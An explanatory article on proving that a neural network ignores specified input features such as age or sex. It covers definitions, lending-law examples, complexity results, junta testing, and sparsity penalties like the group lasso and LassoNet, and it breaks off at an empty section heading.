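# Certifying that a neural network ignores specified input features

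## What it means for a network to ignore an input

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into one or more outputs. A computer has adjusted the function's internal constants to fit examples. Each number in the list, or category represented by numbers, is an input feature. Certifying that a network ignores a feature means proving that changing that feature alone never changes the output. This matters when someone has promised that a model doesn't use something it receives, such as an applicant's sex or a hospital's code.

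*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) uses a lender's network to explain what it means to ignore an input. The network receives two features, the amount requested and the applicant's age. Suppose it refuses requests above 10,000 from people over 60 and approves everything else. A 45-year-old and a 65-year-old who both ask for 15,000 get different answers, though they differ only in age. If both ask for 5,000, both get the loan. The network therefore uses age for requests above 10,000 and ignores it for the rest, so a claim that the network ignores age is unclear unless it gives the range of inputs covered.

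Such a pair can matter in law. The lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in Finland based on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he would have met the company's criteria had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A Finnish tribunal prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018, as the European Data Protection Board notes in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

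American law is less strict about age than about sex or race. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a statistically sound scoring system may use age if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. The scoring company FICO goes further, telling borrowers on its consumer site, myFICO, that their date of birth appears on the credit report but that its scores do not consider age. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from April of that year, the Bureau stopped interpreting the credit statute as covering neutral criteria that have unequal effects. It therefore matters more whether a model uses a forbidden input directly. On 29 October, Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit challenging the rule.

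Anyone with access to a network can test whether it ignores age by changing only the age in an input and running it again. If the answer changes, the network doesn't ignore age. There is interest in proof because matching answers, however many, can't establish that the network does ignore it. A continuous feature has infinitely many values, and the next one tested might change the answer.

The lender could also delete the age column, and the network would then trivially ignore age (Boetius and Leue, 2023, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*). But deletion means training a new network, and sometimes the feature has a permitted use. Urban and colleagues imagine a lender that may consider age only above some threshold. A lender that favours applicants over 62, as the American rule allows, might want to show that its network ignores age for applicants aged 18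 to 61.

### Layers, scores and decisions

These networks compute in layers, a design that *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes in detail. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. Units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's results. The output layer also computes weighted sums, usually without ReLU. An input feature's first-layer column consists of all the weights that connect it to the first hidden layer.

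The score is the number the network outputs. A decision is a label based on scores, such as "approve" whenever the score exceeds a threshold, or whichever of several labels has the highest score.

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the score is given by a linear formula. A feature may be missing from the formula in some regions but not others, so a network can ignore a feature in one region and still use it elsewhere.

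### The exact definition

Let f be the network's score or its decision, and let D be the domain, the set of inputs over which someone makes the claim. Then f ignores the feature x_j on D if

f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ in D that differ only in x_j.

When a network must ignore several features at once, x and x′ may differ in any or all of those features but must agree in the rest. The domain is often a box that gives each feature a range. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, give the example of weekly working hours between 1 and 100. *Fairify* (2022) calls a claim about a smaller box that the user picks "targeted fairness".

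Networks usually receive a category as several numbers, with a 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the others, so sex might be encoded as (1, 0) or (0, 1). Changing only the first number gives (0, 0) or (1, 1), neither of which is a valid input. Since no two valid inputs differ in that number alone, every network trivially ignores it on the valid inputs. The claim that a network ignores sex is therefore informative only if both numbers change together. This problem does not arise on a box, where a network that ignores each of two features separately also ignores them jointly, because one can change first and then the other without leaving the box.

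The property has several names. Zhang and Sun call it individual fairness, as do Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) in *FairQuant*. Urban and colleagues call it causal fairness, and Boetius and Leue call it dependency fairness. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives a more general definition with two thresholds, one for how far the protected attributes may differ and another for the remaining features. Exact independence is the case where the first threshold allows any change and the second is zero.

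A network's decision is independent of a feature if changing that feature alone, by any amount and from any starting point in the domain, never changes the decision. Most verification tools address a different property, robustness, which concerns small changes to any of the features around one known input. Kim and colleagues explain that a robustness tool can't check independence by expanding the neighbourhood around that input to cover the whole domain. The tool would then have to prove that every input receives the same decision, which is false for any useful classifier.

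A network that ignores an input may still use the information that input carries. For example, a network that ignores age may still infer age from a proxy, such as a ZIP code where many older people live. The definition doesn't rule this out, because it holds the ZIP code fixed while age changes.

### A linear score and a small network

If x_j can vary on its own over some range, a linear score w·x + b = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b ignores it exactly when w_j = 0. Otherwise, varying x_j changes the score by at most |w_j| times the length of the range. With a weight of −0.01 per year and ages from 18 to 98, age can lower the score by up to 0.8. If age is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weight becomes −0.8 though the model is the same, so the size of a weight is uninformative without the feature's range. When the score is compared with a threshold to make a decision, it is harder to tell whether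 the decision ignores a feature, even for a linear score. Changing a feature with a non-zero weight may never move anyone's score across the threshold, and checking this can take a great deal of computation when the inputs are yes-or-no.

One hidden layer is enough to break the link between weights and use. Take

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2).

Suppose a ReLU network has two hidden units, one receiving x1 + x2 and the other receiving x2, and its output f is the first unit minus the second. When both features lie between 0 and 1 (the unit square), neither unit's input is negative, so ReLU changes nothing and f = (x1 + x2) − x2 = x1. The network therefore ignores x2 on the unit square, even though both hidden units have a non-zero weight on x2.

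With the same weights, the claim is false on a larger box where x2 can go down to −1. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −1, the two sums are −0.5 and −1, so ReLU turns both into 0 and the score is 0. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, the score is 0.5.

(The cancellation is exact for real numbers, which is also how Urban and colleagues treat the values inside a network when they define the property. A computer that rounds x1 + x2 before it subtracts x2 can be off in the last digits.)

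### Weaker and stronger versions of the claim

People who say that a model does not use a feature may have any of several claims in mind, and these can come apart.

Claims of independence can differ in their domain. A box contains combinations of inputs that never occur. For example, if age runs from 18 to 90 and employment from 0 to 60 years, the box includes a 20-year-old with 50 years of employment. A failure at that point refutes the claim for the box, though it may harm nobody. The claim can instead be limited to the support of the data, roughly the inputs that can occur. If x2 is never negative in practice, the small network above satisfies the claim on the support but not on the larger box.

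A network can ignore a feature on the support and still depend on it. Suppose a network receives both age and date of birth. No two possible applicants on a given day differ in age alone, so there are no pairs to compare, and even a score equal to age counts as ignoring age on the support. A box at least avoids this problem and is easy to specify, whereas a lender can only guess at the exact support from past applicants.

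Another version requires equality at almost all inputs, allowing exceptions of zero volume. For the score of a ReLU network on a box, this is no weaker than the exact claim. The score is continuous, so if it differs between two inputs, it also differs for all pairs close enough to them, and those pairs fill a positive volume. This argument fails for decisions because they jump at the threshold. Suppose the score is x2 on the unit square and applicants with scores above 0 are approved. Two values of x2 drawn at random from the interval give the same decision with probability 1, but every approved applicant would be refused at x2 = 0. If x2 is a scaled count of earlier loans, many real people have a value of exactly 0, so "almost all" has to be defined by their distribution instead of by volume.

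A certificate can cover either the network's score or the decision based on it. If the score ignores a feature, so does any decision that depends only on the score and a fixed threshold. However, a decision can ignore a feature that the score uses. Suppose the score is x1 + 0.1·x2, with x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and a lender approves applicants who score above 0.5. Every applicant is then approved, whatever the value of x2. A certificate that the decision ignores x2 would be correct, but x2 could still affect borrowers' interest rates if the lender also sets those from the score.

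Approximate claims allow some dependence and quantify it. One kind bounds the score, so that changing x_j moves it by at most ε. Boetius and Leue use a similar tolerance to define robustness over a whole domain. The other kind bounds the share of inputs for which some change in x_j changes the label, so that it is at most δ. On the box where x1 runs from 0 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1, changing x2 can move the small network's score by as much as 1. If approval requires a score above 0.5, applicants with x1 at or below 0.5 are never approved, while the decision for everyone else depends on x2. So δ is 50%. However, redrawing x2 at random for a random applicant changes the decision only about 23% of the time. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives one of them should make clear which it is.

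A small ε does not guarantee a small δ. If the score is 0.5 + 0.001·x2, with x2 again between −1 and 1, the score moves by at most 0.002, but x2 still determines every decision at a threshold of 0.5. A score of 10 + 5·x2 can move by as much as 10, but it always stays above that threshold, so x2 never changes the decision.

The share also depends on who applies. In Urban and colleagues' worked example, where amount and age are both scaled from 0 to 1, age can change the decision for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75. That is 21% of all inputs if every amount is equally likely, and more if applicants tend to request amounts in that range. The analysis skipped amounts above 0.75 to save computation, so 21% is a minimum even if every amount is equally likely.

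### Certificates and counterexamples

A certificate is a checkable argument that a stated property holds for every input in the domain, or for a stated share of those inputs. A counterexample to independence is a pair of inputs that differ only in the specified feature but receive different outputs, like the two applicants for 15,000. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on both inputs.

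A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always determines whether the claim is true, given enough time. Boetius and Leue include part of completeness in their definition of soundness, so their sound verifier reports that a property holds if and only if it does. In practice a verifier can give three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. Zhang and Sun stress that a sound verifier's "yes" is sufficient but not necessary for independence, so a network may have the property even if the verifier fails to prove it.

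The small network shows how that can happen. Suppose x1 is fixed at 0.5 and x2 ranges from 0 to 1. The score is always 0.5, because x2 enters both hidden units and cancels. A crude verifier that bounds each hidden unit separately does not account for this cancellation. It bounds the first unit between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1, which places the score between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to show that x2 has no effect, so the verifier, which is sound but incomplete, can only return "inconclusive".

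A verifier that can't certify the whole domain may still certify part of it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a toy hiring network that receives an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. There are 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. Their method fails to certify the full set, so it splits the set by interview score. It proves that gender makes no difference at scores of 4 and 5, which covers 12 pairs, and, after another split, at a score of 3, which covers 6 more. The certified share is then 18 of 30, or 60%. It can never reach 100%, because a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets a positive answer and the matching man a negative one. The other 11 pairs are still undecided, so a certified share is a lower bound on the part of the domain where the decision ignores the feature.

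## Mathematical results on how hard the question is

The toy hiring network has only 30 pairs of applicants who differ in gender alone, so a computer could run it on all of them. With 50 yes-or-no features, each feature has 2^49 pairs that differ in that feature alone, about 560 trillion, and checking a million pairs a second would take almost 18 years. Checking a single applicant still takes only two runs, so the difficulty lies in covering every applicant. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, gives precise results about this difficulty.

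Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied classifiers with binary features and binary decisions. They call a feature globally redundant if changing it never changes the decision, whatever the input. They prove that checking whether a ReLU network ignores a given set of features is coNP-complete, even for a classifier that only applies a threshold to a single linear score. For decision trees, the check takes time polynomial in the tree's size.

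### What coNP-complete means

A yes-or-no question is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this network ignore sex on all inputs?" is in coNP because two inputs that differ only in sex but get different outputs prove the "no", and checking them takes two runs of the network. Nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every "yes".

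A problem is coNP-complete if it belongs to coNP and every other problem in coNP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast, exact method for finding ignored features would therefore give a fast method for every problem in coNP, such as checking that a logical formula is true whatever values its variables take. This would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

The result concerns the worst case. Many networks are easy to check, such as one whose weights on a feature are all zero. But if P and NP differ, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network, so a sound verifier will either run for a very long time on some networks or return "inconclusive".

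### Why a linear decision can be hard

Take the rule 10·x1 + x2 ≥ 5, where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. The sum can be 0, 1, 10 or 11, so the rule approves exactly when x1 = 1. Although x2 has a weight of 1, it never changes the decision.

European governments once voted under a rule like this. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) describes how, from 1958 to 1972, the ministers of the European Economic Community needed 12 of 17 votes to adopt certain proposals from the European Commission. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Every other country had an even number of votes, so the total without Luxembourg was never 11, and Luxembourg's vote could not change the outcome. For decisions that did not require a Commission proposal, at least four of the six countries also had to agree. Luxembourg could then decide the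 outcome only when the three large countries were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands were against.

Luxembourg's case is easy because the other weights are all even. In general there is no such shortcut. Let a_1, …, a_n be positive integers and T a whole number, let each x_i and z be 0 or 1, and consider the rule

a_1x_1 + … + a_nx_n + z ≥ T + 1.

The rule approves when the weighted sum of the x's is at least T + 1 if z = 0, or at least T if z = 1. The sum is a whole number, so z makes a difference only when the sum is exactly T. The rule therefore depends on z if and only if some subset of the a's adds up to T. With weights 3, 5 and 9, the possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17, so the rule depends on z if T is 12 but not if T is 11.

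The subset-sum problem, a classic hard problem, asks whether some subset of a list of integers adds up to a target. Bassan and colleagues use an argument based on this problem, with a weight of 1/2 on z, to prove that the linear case is coNP-complete. The hardness carries over to ReLU networks because a single linear unit is a very small network.

The argument relies on very large weights. If the weights are small integers, a program can keep a list of the reachable totals and extend it one weight at a time. With 50 weights of at most 1,000 each, no total exceeds 50,000, so the program needs at most about 2.5 million steps, even though there are 2^50 subsets. A credit scorecard that awards whole points is therefore easy to check exactly. With weights of 50 digits, the list could become far too long to store.

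### Continuous features

Continuous features make the linear case easy for another reason. Suppose a linear score has a threshold t and every feature can take any value in its range. The other features together then contribute some amount r, which can be anything between a minimum m and a maximum M. If x_j has a non-zero weight and contributes between lo and hi, it changes the decision whenever

r + lo < t ≤ r + hi.

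Such an r exists if m + lo < t ≤ M + hi, that is, if the box contains at least one refused applicant and one approved applicant. So on a box, a linear decision ignores a feature with a non-zero weight only if it gives every applicant the same answer. For example, under the rule 10·x1 + x2 ≥ 5, the decision depends on x2 when x1 = 0.45. The argument uses only the two extreme values of x_j, so it also covers a yes-or-no feature such as sex, as long as the other features are continuous. If some of the others are also yes-or-no, the possible values of r can have gaps, and the subset-sum problem can arise again.

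This conflicts with the appendix to Bassan and colleagues' paper, which states that the hardness proofs for a linear unit remain valid for continuous inputs. That can't be right on a full box unless P = NP, because computing the lowest and highest possible scores answers the question. The subset-sum argument fails there because, with fractional x's, the weighted sum can equal any T between 0 and the total of the weights, whether or not a subset adds up to T. The appendix also extends the results to features with a fixed number of discrete values, and the box argument does not affect that extension.

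For ReLU networks the problem stays hard on a box. The same appendix cites earlier proofs that, with continuous inputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network's output can meet a given condition. A small construction turns this into a question about one feature. Let g be any ReLU network, add a feature z between 0 and 1, and define

f(x, z) = ReLU(g(x) + z − 1).

If g is never positive, f is always 0 and ignores z. If g(x) is positive for some x, f equals g(x) at z = 1 and a smaller value at z = 0. A fast, exact test of whether f ignores z would therefore also determine whether g is ever positive.

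### Why decision trees are easier

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. To find out whether the tree ignores x_j, Bassan and colleagues compare every pair of leaves with different decisions. If the paths to two such leaves conflict on x_j and on no other feature, then two inputs that differ only in x_j can reach those leaves, so the tree depends on x_j. If no pair meets this condition, the tree ignores x_j. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 pairs to compare. The method also works for continuous features.

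A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions, each with a simple formula. However, 100 hidden units have 2^100 combinations of "on" and "off", so there can be far too many regions to compare in pairs.

### Finding every ignored feature

Someone checking a model may want a list of all the features it ignores. A set of features is sufficient if their values always determine the decision, which means the model ignores all the remaining features together. Bassan and colleagues prove that only one sufficient set is minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. Finding the smallest sufficient set therefore doesn't require searching through every subset of the features, of which there are about a million when there are twenty features.

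The proof is short if the domain is a product, meaning it contains every combination of the features' allowed values, as a box does. Let S1 and S2 be sufficient sets, and let x and x′ be two inputs that agree on every feature the sets share. Let y be the input that takes its values from x for the features in S1 and from x′ for all the others. Then y agrees with x on S1, so f(y) = f(x), and it agrees with x′ on S2, so f(y) = f(x′). Therefore f(x) = f(x′), and the shared features are sufficient. If there were two different minimal sets, the features they share would form a smaller sufficient set, which contradicts minimality.

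On a product domain, as on a box, a network that ignores each of several features individually also ignores them jointly, because the features can change one at a time without leaving the domain.

One verifier call per feature is enough to find a minimal set of features that determines the decision. The procedure starts with all features and goes through them in any order, dropping each one if the verifier proves that the remaining features still determine the decision. A single call can take exponential time in the worst case. If an incomplete verifier returns "inconclusive", the procedure keeps the feature, so the final set still determines the decision but may be larger than necessary.

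Explaining one decision can be harder than finding the features that matter across all decisions. Suppose a model approves applicants who meet at least five of ten criteria. If an applicant meets all ten, any five of them guarantee approval, so that decision has 252 minimal explanations. Across all applicants, every criterion matters, so the only minimal set contains all ten. Bassan and colleagues show that for networks and decision trees, finding the smallest explanation of a single decision belongs to a harder class of problems than finding the smallest set that works for every input. For linear rules, finding the set that works for every input is in the harder class.

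Once a network is proved to ignore a feature, one can remove the feature without retraining by fixing it at an allowed value and adding its now constant contribution to each first-layer unit's bias. *Propositional Independence* (Lang, Liberatore and Marquis, 2011) describes the same equivalence for logical formulas: a formula is independent of a set of variables if and only if it can be rewritten without them. It is easy to check whether a variable appears in a formula, but a variable can appear without affecting the formula's truth value, and deciding whether it has no effect is also coNP-complete.

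These results require the domain to be a product, meaning that every combination of feature values is possible. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, so the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and let f = x1. As with age and date of birth, neither feature can change alone, so f trivially ignores each of them. But f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1, so f does not ignore the two together. There are two minimal sufficient sets, x1 alone and x2 alone, and the procedure keeps whichever feature it examines last. A lender that deleted both features because each had passed on its own would change its decisions. The uniqueness proof by Bassan and colleagues works for both discrete and continuous features, but it requires a product domain, although they write that it needs no assumptions about the input domain.

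### Counting the affected inputs

If a feature does matter, one may want to know for how many inputs. Bassan and colleagues study a count of this kind: they fix the values of some features and count the combinations of values for the others that leave the decision unchanged. Computing this number is #P-complete for linear rules and ReLU networks with binary inputs, but takes polynomial time for decision trees. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, such as the number of ways to make a logical formula true. Computing the exact count is at least as hard as determining whether the decision ignores the varied features, which it does exactly when every combination leaves it unchanged.

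For one feature in a linear rule, the share of affected inputs is the Banzhaf index from the study of voting, which measures how often one voter decides the result if all combinations of the other votes are equally likely. Luxembourg's index was 0 under the simple rule and 1/32 under the rule that also required four countries. *Generating functions partitioning algorithm for computing power indices in weighted voting games* (2010) notes that computing these indices is #P-complete, but also lists methods that are much faster than trying every combination. With n voters, one method takes on the order of n·2^(n/2) steps for a single voter. That is about 1.7 billion steps for 50 voters, which is feasible on a laptop.

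The count is also easy if many features share the same weight, because only the number of features switched on at each weight matters. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for rules with a bounded number of distinct weights. With 60 features, 20 at each of three weights, there are only 21^3 = 9,261 cases.

Estimating the share approximately takes far less computation than finding it exactly, because anyone can do it by testing random inputs, however large the network. But sampling cannot distinguish a share of zero from one so small that the sample misses it.

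### When the weights are hidden

An outside auditor can often run a model but not see its weights. Suppose the model has n yes-or-no features and outputs 0 on every input the auditor has tried. It could still output 1 on a single untried input, and would then depend on the feature x_j, so the auditor must try all 2^n inputs to be certain that the model ignores x_j. With 30 features, a million random queries have less than a 0.1% chance of finding that single input.

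For a model with many features, a proof of exact independence has to use the weights or something else the auditor knows about the function. For example, if the auditor knows that the model outputs a linear score, two queries that differ only in x_j are enough to find the weight on x_j.

### Testing whether a few features are enough

Queries can support the weaker claim that a function is close to one that ignores most of its features. In *Testing Juntas*, Blais calls a function a k-junta if it depends on at most k of its n features. A function is ε-far from being a k-junta if every k-junta differs from it on at least a fraction ε of inputs. A tester must accept any k-junta, and reject any function that is ε-far from being one, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. It may give either answer for other functions.

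In 2009 the best tester became one that needs only on the order of k/ε + k log k queries, however many features there are. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, describes it as follows:

1. Divide the features at random into a very large number of groups, all of which start out active.
2. Draw two random inputs, x and y, and make a copy of x in which the features in active groups take their values from y.
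3. If the copy and x give different outputs, repeatedly halve the set of changed groups to find one that contains a feature the function depends on. Make that group inactive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 12(k + 1)/ε times. Reject if k + 1 groups turn up, and otherwise accept.

A k-junta always passes, because every group found contains a feature that matters and there can be at most k such groups. If a function is ε-far from every k-junta, the random grouping keeps it at least ε/2-far with probability at least 5/6. In that case, each round has at least an ε/2 chance of finding another group until the tester has found k + 1. The tester needs at most 2(k + 1)/ε rounds on average and is allowed six times that many, so it runs out of rounds with probability at most 1/6. Such a function therefore passes with probability at most 1/3.

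For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the test takes 13,200 rounds of two queries each, plus at most about 1,400 queries for the halving. The total is the same for a thousand features or a million. A true k-junta never fails, however many times the test is repeated, and five runs cut the chance of wrongly accepting to about 0.4%.

Suppose a lender states that its model uses only 10 of 200 features. A rejection disproves this, since the tester has found 11 separate groups of features that each contain one the model uses. An acceptance is much weaker evidence. It doesn't reveal which ten features the model uses, so sex could be one of them. The model could also use sex in a small share of cases that the test missed.

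*Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (2026) cites a proof by Sağlam that any tester needs on the order of k log k queries, and other proofs that it needs on the order of 1/ε. It also gives a tester that uses on the order of k·2^k + 1/ε queries, which improves on k/ε when k is small and ε is tiny. With k = 5 and ε at one in a million, 1/ε is a million while k/ε is five million. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) proved in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* that a tester needs more queries, roughly k^(3/2)/ε, if it has to fix them all in advance.

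Blais's tester assumes that the features vary independently, which is rarely true of real applicants. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) removes this assumption. Its algorithm needs k/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, even if inputs come from an unknown distribution and the share ε is measured under that distribution.

All these testers choose their own inputs. Someone who has only a record of past decisions is in a much worse position. To show that a set of k features is not sufficient, they need two past applicants who agree on all k features but received different decisions. With 2^k possible combinations, it takes around the square root of 2^k applicants before any two are likely to match. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, prove that the number of records required is, up to a constant factor,

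(1/ε) · (√(2^k · log C(n, k)) + log C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. They also prove that finding the k features takes as many records as testing whether k are enough. Ignoring constant factors, for n = 100, k = 30 and ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 25 million records, while a tester that can choose its inputs needs about 3,000 queries.

A tester is allowed to either accept or reject a network that nearly ignores most of its features. One might instead want a test that accepts every function within ε1 of a k-junta and rejects every function at least ε2 away. Chen and Patel (2023), in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing*, prove that the number of queries such a test needs is at least k raised to a power that grows as the gap between ε1 and ε2 shrinks. So no algorithm can do it with a number of queries polynomial in both k and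 1/(ε2 − ε1).

The difficulty comes from not knowing which features matter. For one named yes-or-no feature, with all inputs equally likely, an auditor can flip the feature in randomly chosen inputs and estimate how often the output changes. Half that rate is the distance from the network to the nearest function that ignores the feature, measured as the share of inputs on which the two disagree.

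## Evidence from the weights: sparsity penalties and zero columns

An auditor who can read a network's weights may not need to run the network at all. If the first-layer column of x_j contains only zeros, changing x_j changes no hidden unit and therefore no score or decision. For a layer of 300 units, the check takes 300 comparisons with zero. The certificate holds on every domain, whatever the later layers do. It also holds on a real computer, because a finite number times zero is exactly zero. (A missing value coded as "not a number" is an exception, since it spreads through the sum even when the weight is zero.)

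The certificate is only valid if x_j has no other path to the output. A lender might zero the column for age but still feed the network an age band computed from the same birth date. Some designs also let features bypass the hidden layers. *NIMO* (Xu, Negri and Roth, 2025) describes a model that multiplies each feature by a coefficient and by a correction that a network computes from the other features. On data about Boston house prices, the coefficient for air pollution was exactly zero, so pollution's own term vanished for every house. But pollution could still affect the predicted price through the corrections to other features' terms. Certifying that the model ignores pollution would require both a zero coefficient and a zero column for pollution in the correction network.

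If a category is encoded as several numbers, their weight columns must all be zero or all be equal. For example, if sex is encoded as (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the two columns are identical, either encoding adds the same amounts to the hidden units.

### A feature can have a non-zero column and no effect

The converse of the certificate is false. The running example, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), ignores x2 on the unit square although its column for x2 is (1, 1). With four hidden units, a network can ignore x2 everywhere and still have non-zero weights on it:

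f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2).

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the score is (x1 + x2) − x2 = x1 for all inputs. The column for x2 is (1, −1, 1, −1).

Zheng, Dan and colleagues (2019) prove a weaker converse in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*. If a network ignores a feature, some network of the same shape computes the same function and has a zero column for that feature. As before, one fixes the feature at an allowed value and moves its contribution into the biases. If that value is 0, the contribution is also 0, so zeroing the column is enough. In the running example, fixing x2 at 0 gives ReLU(x1) − ReLU(0), which equals x1 on the unit square. The two networks can still differ outside the domain. For example, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −1, the original gives 0 and the rewritten one gives 0.5.

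Zheng and colleagues needed this result for NOTEARS-MLP, a method that learns a graph of which variables in a dataset influence which others. It trains one network per variable and draws an arrow from X_k to X_j only if the network that predicts X_j has a non-zero column for X_k. Because of the result, the method can look for zero columns without ruling out any function that ignores a feature. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) restates the result too strongly, as if a given network were independent of a feature only when that feature's column is zero; the four-unit network above is a counterexample.

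The hardness results of the previous section still apply when a network is rewritten. Zeroing a column is quick, but proving that the scores stay the same requires proving that the original network ignored the feature. Without that proof, the zero column certifies only the new network.

### Penalties that remove whole columns

Sparsity penalties are for cases where nobody has chosen which features to drop and training has to find some that the model can do without.

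The most common penalty, called L2 or weight decay, adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the training loss. It shrinks each weight in proportion to the weight's size, so each training step might multiply a useless weight by 0.999. After 1,000 steps the weight is at 37% of its starting value, and it never reaches zero.

An L1 penalty, also called the lasso, adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. Its pull toward zero doesn't weaken as a weight shrinks, so it can produce exact zeros, but it acts on each weight separately. If it removes 299 of a feature's 300 weights, the feature can still affect the output through the last one. Dinh and Ho (2020) object in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* that a feature drops out only when all its connections reach zero together, which the ordinary lasso is not designed to achieve.

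The group lasso treats each column as a unit. Training minimizes

loss + λ(‖w_1‖ + … + ‖w_n‖),

where w_j is the column of x_j and ‖w_j‖ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Moving a column away from zero in any direction costs λ per unit of length. A zero column therefore stays at zero unless some direction reduces the loss at a rate faster than λ.

*Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification* (2017) combines the two penalties. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the combined penalty for each column as (1 − α) times the sum of the absolute weights plus α times the column's Euclidean length. This penalty can remove whole features and also set individual weights to zero in the remaining columns. If a sparse network approximates the true relationship best, the prediction error grows only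 logarithmically with the number of features.

Ordinary gradient descent still fails to produce exact zeros with the group lasso. The penalty's gradient has length λ however short the column is, so with a step size of η the penalty always moves the column by ηλ. Suppose ηλ = 0.05 and a column has a single weight, currently 0.02. The next step moves it to −0.03, the one after that moves it back to 0.02, and so on. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (Kolb, Frost and colleagues, 2025) shows this failure on a problem with two features, where gradient descent never settles at the correct answer of zero.

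A proximal step solves the problem. The program first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which gives a provisional column v_j, and then replaces it with

w_j = max(0, 1 − ηλ/‖v_j‖) · v_j.

With ηλ = 0.05, the column (0.024, −0.032) has length 0.04 and becomes exactly (0, 0). The column (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and shrinks by a tenth, to (0.27, 0.36). Training with plain gradient descent and deleting short columns afterwards also gives a valid certificate, but the deletion changes the network, so its accuracy has to be measured again.

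### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, combine a linear model with a network. The score is

θ_1x_1 + … + θ_nx_n + g(x),

where g is an ordinary network. The linear part is a skip layer, because it connects the inputs directly to the output. Training adds an L1 penalty on the θ's and requires every first-layer weight of x_j to be at most M·|θ_j| in absolute value. With the default M = 10 and θ_j = 0.02, no first-layer weight of x_j can exceed 0.2. If θ_j is zero, the whole column must be zero too, and both paths from x_j to the output close together. With M = 0 the method reduces to the linear lasso, and as M grows without limit it approaches an unpenalized network.

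Training starts with all features and no penalty. The program then repeatedly raises the penalty λ by a small factor and takes gradient steps, each followed by a proximal step that solves for θ_j and its column together. Features drop out until none are left, so one run produces a series of networks, each with its own list of zero columns. Lemhadri and colleagues found that starting with all features gave better predictions than starting with none and adding them.

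They tested the selection on six datasets by training a new network with one hidden layer on only the 50 selected features. The table gives its accuracy on held-out data. The last column is the best result among three other ways of choosing 50 features: the Fisher score, HSIC-Lasso and principal feature analysis.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy with all | LassoNet's 50 | Best other 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
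| Mouse proteins | 77 | 99.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 92.8% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Clothing images | 784 | 83.3% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| Spoken letters (ISOLET) | 617 | 95.3% | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Object photographs | 400 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Smartphone activity | 561 | 85.3% | 84.9% | 82.9% |

On the smartphone data, dropping 511 of 561 features lowers a network's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. On spoken letters, the drop is almost seven points. LassoNet is always at least as accurate as the alternatives, but its lead is at most two points. These accuracies are for the retrained networks, so an auditor should check the weights of whichever network the lender uses.

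Retraining can also undo the certificate. Lemhadri and colleagues suggest setting the dropped features to zero in the training data. If a feature is always zero during training, the gradient of the loss with respect to its column is zero, so without weight decay the column keeps its random starting values. The network can then respond to the feature if it later takes nonzero values. Deleting the column removes this risk.

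### Stochastic gates and D-Gating

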